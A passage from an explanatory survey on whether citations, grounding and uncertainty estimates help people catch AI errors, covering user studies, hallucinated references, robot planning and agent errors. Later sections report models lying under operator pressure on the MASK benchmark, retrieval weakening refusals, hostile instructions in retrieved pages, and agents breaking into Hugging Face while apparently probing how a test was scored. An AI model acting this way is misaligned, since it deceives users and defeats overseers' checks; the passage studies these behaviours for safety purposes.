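None of these experiments applied grounding in an image, citations and confidence estimates to the same answers. How well the combination works depends on whether the methods miss the same errors. Suppose each method misses 20 out of 100 wrong answers. If the misses are independent, all three methods miss the same answer 0.8% of the time (0.2³), which is fewer than one in 100. But if 15 of the wrong answers share a cause that makes every method miss them, the combination misses at least 15.

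A false source can be such a cause. If the pharmacy's label and the web page both repeat an outdated limit for Zelmarin, the answer matches the photograph, has a supporting citation and comes with high confidence. An early mistake can have the same effect. A model that misreads the name on the box may retrieve the leaflet for the wrong medicine, quote it correctly and give the same dose every time. Checking the dose against that leaflet would not reveal the mistake, but checking the name against the photograph might.

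An answer can also be faithful to a correct source that doesn't apply to the user, such as a leaflet for the wrong tablet strength. All three methods check what the answer contains, so they can miss what it leaves out. An answer that gives the right dose but omits the warning about grapefruit juice could pass every check.

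## Do citations and stated confidence help people catch errors?

A citation or confidence estimate prevents harm only if the user acts on it, by opening the source or heeding the warning. Experiments suggest that citations make people trust answers more, whether or not the sources support the answers. Expressions of doubt make people more careful, but they help most when people can look up the answer elsewhere.

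### Trust and well-placed trust

Trust is well placed if people believe right answers and doubt wrong ones. To measure this, many researchers give participants a question with an AI's answer and record which answer the participants submit, because asking people how much they trust a chatbot can't show whether their trust is well placed. Accepting a wrong answer is called overreliance, and rejecting a right one is called underreliance.

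Suppose a chatbot answers yes/no questions and is right half the time. A developer tries two warnings:

| Version | Users accept right answers | Users accept wrong answers | Average acceptance | Users' own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 90% | 80% | 85% | 55% |
| Warning on everything | 60% | 50% | 55% | 55% |
| Warning mostly on wrong answers | 90% | 30% | 60% | 80% |

The blanket warning lowers trust a lot, but users are wrong as often as before, because they reject correct answers as readily as incorrect ones. If researchers measured only trust or acceptance, both warnings would appear to work.

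### Do people trust answers just for having citations?

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. Each participant saw zero, one or five citations per answer. For about half of those who saw citations, the links came from other participants' questions and were unrelated to the answer.

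Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. After adjusting for participants' backgrounds, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by about 0.13. According to the paper's abstract, citations raised trust even when they were random, but a gain of 0.13 is small enough to be due to chance. The analysis also treated each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes small differences look more certain than they are. The study didn't record whether the answers were right, so it can't show whether the extra trust was justified.

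A larger but less controlled study used Search Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous AI search tools and vote for the better answer. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes and estimated how features of an answer related to its chance of winning. For about 800 conversations, they also had a language model judge whether each cited page supported the claim it was attached to.

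Users tended to vote for answers with more citations. The coefficient was 0.29 for citations that supported the claim and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, so users seemed to value the two almost equally. On the study's normalized scale, a one-unit advantage in either was associated with about a one-third increase in the odds of winning. Citations that contradicted the claim made no clear difference. These are correlations, and answers with many irrelevant citations may have had other qualities that users liked. But a model trained on such votes could learn to add citations whether or not they supported anything.

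### How often do people open the sources?

Most people rarely check citations. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, participants checked the citations on 193 of 1,976 answers, or about 10%, and checking only meant hovering over a citation to see its web address. Those who checked trusted the answer less, perhaps because they were already suspicious. After checking a random citation, participants trusted the chatbot's later answers no less than before.

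People click sources even less often in ordinary web searches. According to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*, the Pew Research Center tracked nearly 69,000 Google searches by 900 US adults in March 2025, and people followed a link inside Google's AI summary only about 1% of the time. Pew also found that people who saw a summary clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits, versus 15% for people who saw none. Many searches are for trivial facts that nobody needs to check, so the 1% doesn't measure how often people check something important.

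People also overstate how often they read linked sources. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a study using medical questions, participants clicked a link for about a third of the answers but claimed to have relied on their own reading of the linked sources for about two-thirds. Some may have counted reading the titles. One participant assumed an answer was right if the title of a link agreed with it.

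### Does "I'm not sure" make people more careful?

Kim and colleagues mainly studied expressions of doubt. They gave 404 people eight yes/no medical questions and let them use any resources they liked. Most participants also saw answers from an AI search engine, which were right on four questions and wrong on the other four. For two groups, half of the AI's answers began with an expression of doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). The estimated results, in percent of questions, were:

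| Group | Same answer as the AI | Right answer | Did their own web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4 | 74.2 | 92.9 |
| AI, no doubt expressed | 80.9 | 63.9 | 19.1 |
| AI, "I'm not sure" | 74.8 | 72.8 | 27.0 |
| AI, "It's not clear" | 77.6 | 67.9 | 23.2 |

First-person doubt raised participants' accuracy by 9 percentage points and lowered their agreement with the AI by 6. The additional answers they rejected must have been mostly wrong, because the AI was right half the time and rejecting more answers indiscriminately would have left accuracy about the same. Doubt worded generally had a smaller effect that could be due to chance.

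The researchers had assigned the doubt to answers at random, so it was unrelated to whether an answer was correct. It seems to have helped by prompting people to check other sources. In the first-person group, participants did their own search for 34% of the answers that expressed doubt and 23% of the others. They were about equally accurate on both, so occasional doubt may have made them more careful with all the answers.

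Even when the AI expressed doubt in the first person, participants did no better than those who had no AI and searched for themselves. The AI was deliberately inaccurate, and a more accurate one would have helped more. Participants' desire to use the system also fell from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale when it expressed doubt this way, so a company competing for users has a reason to avoid such wording.

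### What models know and what readers think they know

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of a model's uncertainty readers pick up from its answers. Across several experiments, 301 people read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, calculated from token probabilities.

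The models' confidence had an AUROC (the chance of ranking a right answer above a wrong one) of 0.75 to 0.78, while the readers' estimates scored 0.59 to 0.60, slightly better than guessing. On multiple-choice questions, readers were also overconfident in the models. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The researchers then had the models write explanations that began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". To simulate an honest model, they kept only the cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In these cases, readers' estimates were closer to the models' actual accuracy and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

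But readers did not choose better answers. In the multiple-choice experiments, they submitted the model's answer 82% of the time. When they changed it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's original answers to those questions had been right 39% of the time. Most participants didn't know the subjects, so a warning could make them doubt an answer but couldn't help them pick the right alternative. Kim and colleagues' participants could search the web, which probably explains why doubt improved their accuracy.

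People also respond strongly to small differences in wording. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". But Liu and Cohan found that a model's choice between "possibly" and "likely" is only weakly related to its internal confidence, so readers may be responding to meaningless differences.

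The participants in these experiments were mostly recruited online and answered questions outside their expertise. A doctor might notice a wrong dose without being warned, but might also be too busy to open a link.

### Invented references in scientific papers

Scientific publishing shows how well professionals check citations in practice. Researchers are supposed to know the papers they cite, and moderators, reviewers and editors read a paper before it appears in a journal. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (May 2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues (a different team from the one that developed SAFE) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. These came from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, and from PubMed Central, an archive of journal articles.

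Software searched for the title of each reference in large publication databases and then in Google Scholar. Some references failed this search even before language models became common, for example because of formatting errors, so the researchers counted only the excess over that earlier failure rate as hallucinated. By August 2025, this excess had reached 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. It was higher in papers whose abstracts showed signs of AI writing and in papers by authors with few earlier publications.

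The audit estimates that these four collections gained 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025. The data end in August, so the estimate assumes the trend continued for the rest of the year. PubMed Central accounts for almost two-thirds of the August total, and the researchers checked only a 10% sample of its recent papers.

Another audit found far fewer fabricated references. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) describes a study in *The Lancet* that found 4,046 of them spread across 2,810 biomedical papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 458 in 2025 and 1 in 277 in early 2026. By contrast, an excess of 0.27% in PubMed Central, where papers average about 51 references, works out to roughly 14 fabricated references per 100 papers.

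The difference between counting papers and counting references is too small to explain this gap. The *Lancet* study verified only references with a DOI or a PubMed number, so it may have missed invented references that had neither. The larger audit may also have included references that fail to match for new reasons unrelated to AI. The true number is quite uncertain, but both studies found a steep rise.

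ArXiv's moderators and journals caught only some of the invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those in arXiv submissions got past the moderators, who don't systematically check reference lists. They also traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published journal versions, which still contained 85.3% of the invented references.

Expert reviewers at AI conferences have also missed invented references. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) examines 100 of them in 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, where each paper had three to five reviewers. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found that the number of papers with invented references at a group of language-processing conferences rose from 20 in 2024 to 275 in 2025. A few invented references are easy to miss among dozens of real ones, and reviewers mainly judge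 the research.

Checking could also get harder, because an invented reference that appears in a published paper can get its own entry in Google Scholar, and someone who looks it up may think it is real. The audit accepted a reference if several papers had cited the same title, so it would have missed invented references that authors copied from one another. It also counted only titles that don't exist, so it would have missed citations to real papers that don't support the claim. In HalluHard, this was the more common error once models could search the web.

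### Court filings and a corporate report

In 2023, a US lawyer submitted a legal brief containing judicial opinions that ChatGPT had invented. The problem has continued despite the publicity. Zhao and colleagues cite an April 2026 *New York Times* report in which a top law firm said that AI hallucinations had caused errors in a court filing. An invented case is easier to expose than most hallucinations because opposing lawyers have a strong incentive to look it up, a check that a memo nobody opposes doesn't get.

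A report on AI agents by the accounting firm KPMG had similar problems. According to TechRadar's *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of AI hallucinations*, the company GPTZero found that only 5 of the report's 45 citations accurately pointed to real sources. Some of the other 40 cited real works but garbled the titles or named the wrong authors. GPTZero sells tools for detecting AI text and invented citations, so it benefits from publicizing such cases. It also supplied the data on the NeurIPS papers, and its own staff confirmed each case.

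### Can better interfaces make checking easier?

People may not check an AI model's answers because it takes too much effort. If the supporting passage appeared next to each claim, the reader wouldn't have to open a link and search a long page. An interface could also highlight the doubtful parts of an answer so the reader knows what to check.

Highlighting has had mixed results. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight medical questions with AI answers, half of them wrong. One group saw only the answers. The other groups also saw the model's uncertainty, shown as a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step in a diagram of its reasoning, or red highlighting on uncertain words.

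None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. Highlighting words made participants agree with the AI more often, perhaps because unhighlighted words looked safe. The single score and the diagram made participants less confident in their own answers. The diagram was meant to encourage checking but partly replaced it, leading participants to do fewer web searches and open fewer links.

The questions were hard, which may have hidden some benefit from the displays. Each display used a different measure of uncertainty, so the results may partly reflect the measures rather than the displays. The uncertainty scores also came from an ordinary model, and such scores are often low even for wrong answers. Better estimates might make the same displays more useful.

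The evidence for quoted passages is more indirect. GopherCite's raters could judge whether a quotation supported an answer, but they were paid to do so. A direct test would show people right and wrong answers with and without quotations and measure how often they accepted each. The choice of passage would also matter. If the system had retrieved the Zelmarin leaflet for the wrong tablet strength, the patient could notice only if the interface showed the leaflet's heading as well as the dose.

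Software can take over the simplest check, whether a source exists. A journal could use it to look up every reference before sending a paper to reviewers. But chatbots are unreliable at this. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 language models with web search on 100 references, half of them invented. Their average accuracy was 38%, worse than random guessing. The best model reached 56% by rejecting almost everything, including 88% of the real references. A purpose-built program can do much better, as HalluHard's judge did.

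## Do they help against harmful actions and deliberate deception?

A model that controls a robot or a computer can do damage without saying anything false. For example, it could describe a metal bowl correctly and still put it in a microwave. Grounding and uncertainty estimates can prevent some harmful actions, mainly those caused by a misunderstanding. They help less when a model has the right answer but reports something else.

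### Grounding a robot's plans in what it can do

When a user asks for help with a spilled drink, a language model might suggest a vacuum cleaner, even if the robot can't use one. SayCan, which Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) describe in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, limits the model to a fixed list of skills, such as "find a sponge". Software computes how probable the language model considers each skill as the next step, then multiplies this by the robot's chance of success:

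score = P(skill is a useful next step | instruction) × P(skill succeeds | current situation)

The second factor comes from a network that learned by trial and error in simulation to estimate success from the robot's camera image. Suppose the language model gives "pick up the sponge" a probability of 0.5 and "find a sponge" 0.3. If no sponge is in view, the network might estimate their chances of success at 0.1 and 0.9. Multiplying the two factors gives scores of 0.05 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge first. The system adds this step to the prompt and repeats the calculation.

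SayCan planned correctly for 84% of 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, and the robot completed 74% of them. In a real office kitchen, these figures were 81% and 60%. Without estimates of whether each action would succeed, the language model planned correctly for 67% of the instructions in the mock kitchen. On this measure, grounding halved the failures, from 33% to 16%, although Ahn and colleagues write that it nearly doubled performance. The gain was largest on instructions that depended on the state of the robot and its surroundings, where correct plans rose from 18% to 64%.

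SayCan scores an action partly by how likely the robot is to succeed at it, which doesn't measure whether the robot should do it. If the robot is good at lifting metal bowls into microwaves, its high chance of success raises the score of a dangerous action.

### Asking before acting

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a method that has a robot ask a person when an instruction is unclear. Suppose a user says "place the bowl in the microwave" and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. The language model writes four possible next steps, and software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability, and conformal prediction uses these probabilities to select a set of options that should contain the right action at a chosen rate. The robot carries out the action if the set contains only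 one, and asks the person to choose if it contains several.

Ren and colleagues calibrate on whole tasks, because small risks add up over a longer task and a guarantee for each step would not be enough. For each practice task, they record the lowest probability the model gave to a right action at any step, then use these values to set a single threshold. Labelling 400 practice tasks took about four hours.

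They tested KnowNo on real robots with PaLM-2L, a Google language model from 2023:

| Task | Target | Right plan | Task completed | Robot asked for help | Completed with no help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food on a table | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps | 38% |
| Kitchen tasks | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks | 51% |

The plans met both targets, but in the kitchen the robot completed only 76% of the tasks. The guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out whatever action it chooses, that the text given to the model describes the objects correctly, and that the person gives the right answer. In the sorting task, the robot asked for help at least once in 92% of trials.

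The guarantee holds even with a weaker model, but the robot asks for help more often. With GPT-3.5, which tended to favour the last two options whatever they were, the plans still met the kitchen target, but the robot would have asked for help 86% of the time.

The main weakness for safety is that the target counts all failures equally. A robot that fails 15% of its tasks meets an 85% success target whether those failures involve putting an apple in the wrong bin or starting a fire. A designer would need a much stricter target for dangerous actions, and the robot would then ask about them more often.

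More recent systems apply conformal prediction to models that use images. *CPNav* (2026) uses a vision-language model's scores to build sets of possible moves for a robot searching an unfamiliar place for an object. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026), software predicts the outcomes of several candidate actions and describes each outcome in words, and a vision-language model judges which action is right. *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025) runs conformal path planning and object detection on a small onboard computer that uses less than 30 watts.

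With a vision-language model, the robot doesn't need a correct written description of the scene, but the model can invent or miss objects. As with other conformal guarantees, calibration accounts for these errors only if the robot works in places like those in the calibration data.

### Errors over many steps

A software agent may take hundreds of steps, such as searching, editing files and sending messages. If each step is right 99% of the time and any error ruins the task, the chance of completing 100 steps is

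0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

To finish 90% of such tasks, the agent would need to get about 99.9% of its steps right. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never fixes them. If it noticed and fixed half its errors, it would complete about 61% of the tasks. But some errors can't be fixed, such as sending a confidential file to the wrong person.

Errors may not be independent either. Ou and colleagues warn that a hallucination in one step can grow as an agent builds on it, making it harder for people to notice and intervene.

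Most research on measuring uncertainty still concerns single questions, according to *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026). Measures designed for single answers don't transfer easily to agents. Agreement among repeated answers is already a misleading sign of certainty when a question has several right answers, and an agent can often complete a task in many equally good ways.

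Researchers usually separate uncertainty that more information could remove from uncertainty that nothing could remove. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) argue in *Position* that this distinction is another problem, because in a conversation it depends on what the agent does next. More training data can't settle an ambiguous question, such as the earlier one about Georgia's population, but the agent can remove the uncertainty by asking which Georgia the user means.

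Kirchhof and colleagues propose that agents ask follow-up questions and explain in words what they are unsure about and why. They accept that expressing uncertainty as a number is better when another program has to act on it, for example to stop an agent above a certain risk. They write mainly about conversations with users, not long chains of actions.

### Do models notice their own mistakes?

An agent that noticed its errors as it worked could stop or go back. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, Theron (2026) tested whether models notice their errors on mathematics problems. After each step, four open models stated how confident they were in that step and in their work so far. Claude Opus 5.5, which had the correct solutions, located the first error in 2,017 flawed attempts. Theron checked 30 attempts and agreed with it on 28.

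When the models made their first error in a solution, their average confidence in their work so far was still between 95.1% and 99.9%. Among steps at the same position in a solution, this confidence distinguished sound work from flawed work little or no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.500 to 0.561 (0.5 is chance).

Theron then replaced the confidence stated at the first error with either 95% or 10% and let the models continue. For comparison, Theron did the same after correct steps. The table shows how often the models reached the right answer, in percent:

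| Model | After an error, 95% | After an error, 10% | After a correct step, 95% | After a correct step, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2 | 27.5 | 92.6 | 89.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6 | 20.8 | 81.8 | 68.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.7 | 8.4 | 69.7 | 62.1 |
| Phi-4 | 2.0 | 24.5 | 93.8 | 75.7 |

The low number made the models fix some errors but also abandon correct work. A separate monitor that inserts such doubts therefore helps only if enough of its warnings are right. For Llama, a correct warning adds 10.2 percentage points and a false one subtracts 13.0, so at least 13.0 / (10.2 + 13.0), or 56%, of the warnings must be correct.

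False alarms also add up. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of correct steps, it has a 63% chance of interrupting a flawless 100-step task at least once.

This is a small, single-author study of models with 7 to 14.7 billion parameters solving mathematics problems without tools. It did not include reasoning models, which learn to go back over their work, so frontier agents may do better. It also measured only the models' stated confidence, and their token probabilities might have reflected some of the errors.

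### Do retrieved documents weaken refusals?

Retrieval can make a model more likely to answer questions it should refuse. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) asked 11 models 5,592 harmful questions, with and without five Wikipedia paragraphs. Eight of the models gave unsafe answers clearly more often with the paragraphs, according to an automated judge. For Llama-3-8B, the rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

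Harmful documents explain only a small part of this. About 95% of the sets of paragraphs contained no harmful answer, and the rates for those sets were still higher than without documents:

| Model | Unsafe answers, no documents | Unsafe answers, safe documents |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% |

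Sometimes a model used harmless information in a harmful way. One model, given a passage about police tracking cars by GPS, produced advice on evading pursuit. In other cases, a model added harmful details from memory, although it was instructed to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that safety training covers plain questions well but not requests to summarize sources. Even a single document changed the models' behaviour, and more documents made it worse.

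The instruction to answer from the documents may have contributed to the effect, since the questions without documents came with a different instruction. Retrieval also protected against some attacks. Prompts designed to break a model's refusals without documents failed when documents were present. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's low rates show that the problem is avoidable.

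The results are consistent with two earlier findings that giving models documents makes them decline fewer questions in general and that training them on images can weaken refusals. Developers who do either should test the model's refusals again. Images and retrieved pages can also contain hostile instructions, which a model may follow as if they came from the user.

### Honesty and accuracy

The errors discussed so far come from misunderstanding, missing knowledge or weak refusals, but a model can also have the right answer and give a different one. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025, a different team from the one behind KnowNo) separates honesty from accuracy. It counts a model as accurate if the model's belief is true, and as lying if the model contradicts that belief in a way meant to mislead someone.

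A model's "belief" here is the answer it gives consistently to neutral questions. Suppose the maximum dose of Zelmarin, the invented medicine from earlier, is 3 tablets a day. A chatbot that answers 8 in every situation is honest but inaccurate. A chatbot that answers 3 to neutral questions but tells a customer 8 after its operator instructs it to increase sales is dishonest, even though its belief is accurate.

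The benchmark has 1,500 examples. In each one, a prompt pressures the model to state something false, and separate neutral questions establish what it believes. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds of pressure. In one, the system prompt gives the model private facts and encourages it to tell the user a false story. In another, the model has to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods.

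No model was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. The rest included lies, evasions and cases where the model had no consistent belief. Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of cases, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

Part of the second correlation may come from the scoring. By this definition, a model can lie only if it has a consistent belief. Larger models have consistent beliefs more often, so more of their answers can count as lies. Many of the prompts also ask the model to help mislead other people. A model that complies may be following instructions, which is harmful but differs from deceiving its own user to pursue a goal. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

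Calibration doesn't prevent deliberate deception. Suppose a model answers 100 neutral questions at 90% confidence and gets 90 right, so it is perfectly calibrated. If an operator then pressures it to answer 40 of them falsely, its measured calibration is still perfect because the test didn't include that pressure. The model can also misstate its confidence as well as its answers. This is one reason Bengio and colleagues want their Scientist AI to have no goals of its own.

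Agents can also break rules even when they have all the relevant facts. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

### Can sources and internal signals expose a lie?

Even so, attribution and uncertainty measures can make misreporting easier to detect. A citation check works the same way whether a false statement is a mistake or a lie. If the chatbot has to quote the Zelmarin leaflet, a customer can see that it gives the limit as 3. An operator can also ask the same question neutrally and look for a contradiction, as MASK does.

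There is some evidence that these methods can help detect deception. Ren and colleagues followed GPT-4o's answers with a question that removed the pressure to lie and asked whether the previous answer was true. Its replies matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of the cases labelled clearly honest or dishonest. Internal signals can also reveal a mismatch between what a model detects and what it says. In Hong and Quan's experiments, models described blank images that their internal states had registered as abnormal.

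These results come from models that had little reason to hide anything afterwards. A model concealing a lie could give the same false answer to the neutral question, and the operator would see no contradiction. Quoted sources don't expose lies of omission, and MASK doesn't measure them.

Rare lies are also hard to find with a check this inaccurate. Suppose 10 of 1,000 answers are lies, and the check is right 83.6% of the time on lies and honest answers alike. It would flag about 8 lies and 162 honest answers, so an investigator would have to review about 170 answers to find the 8 lies.
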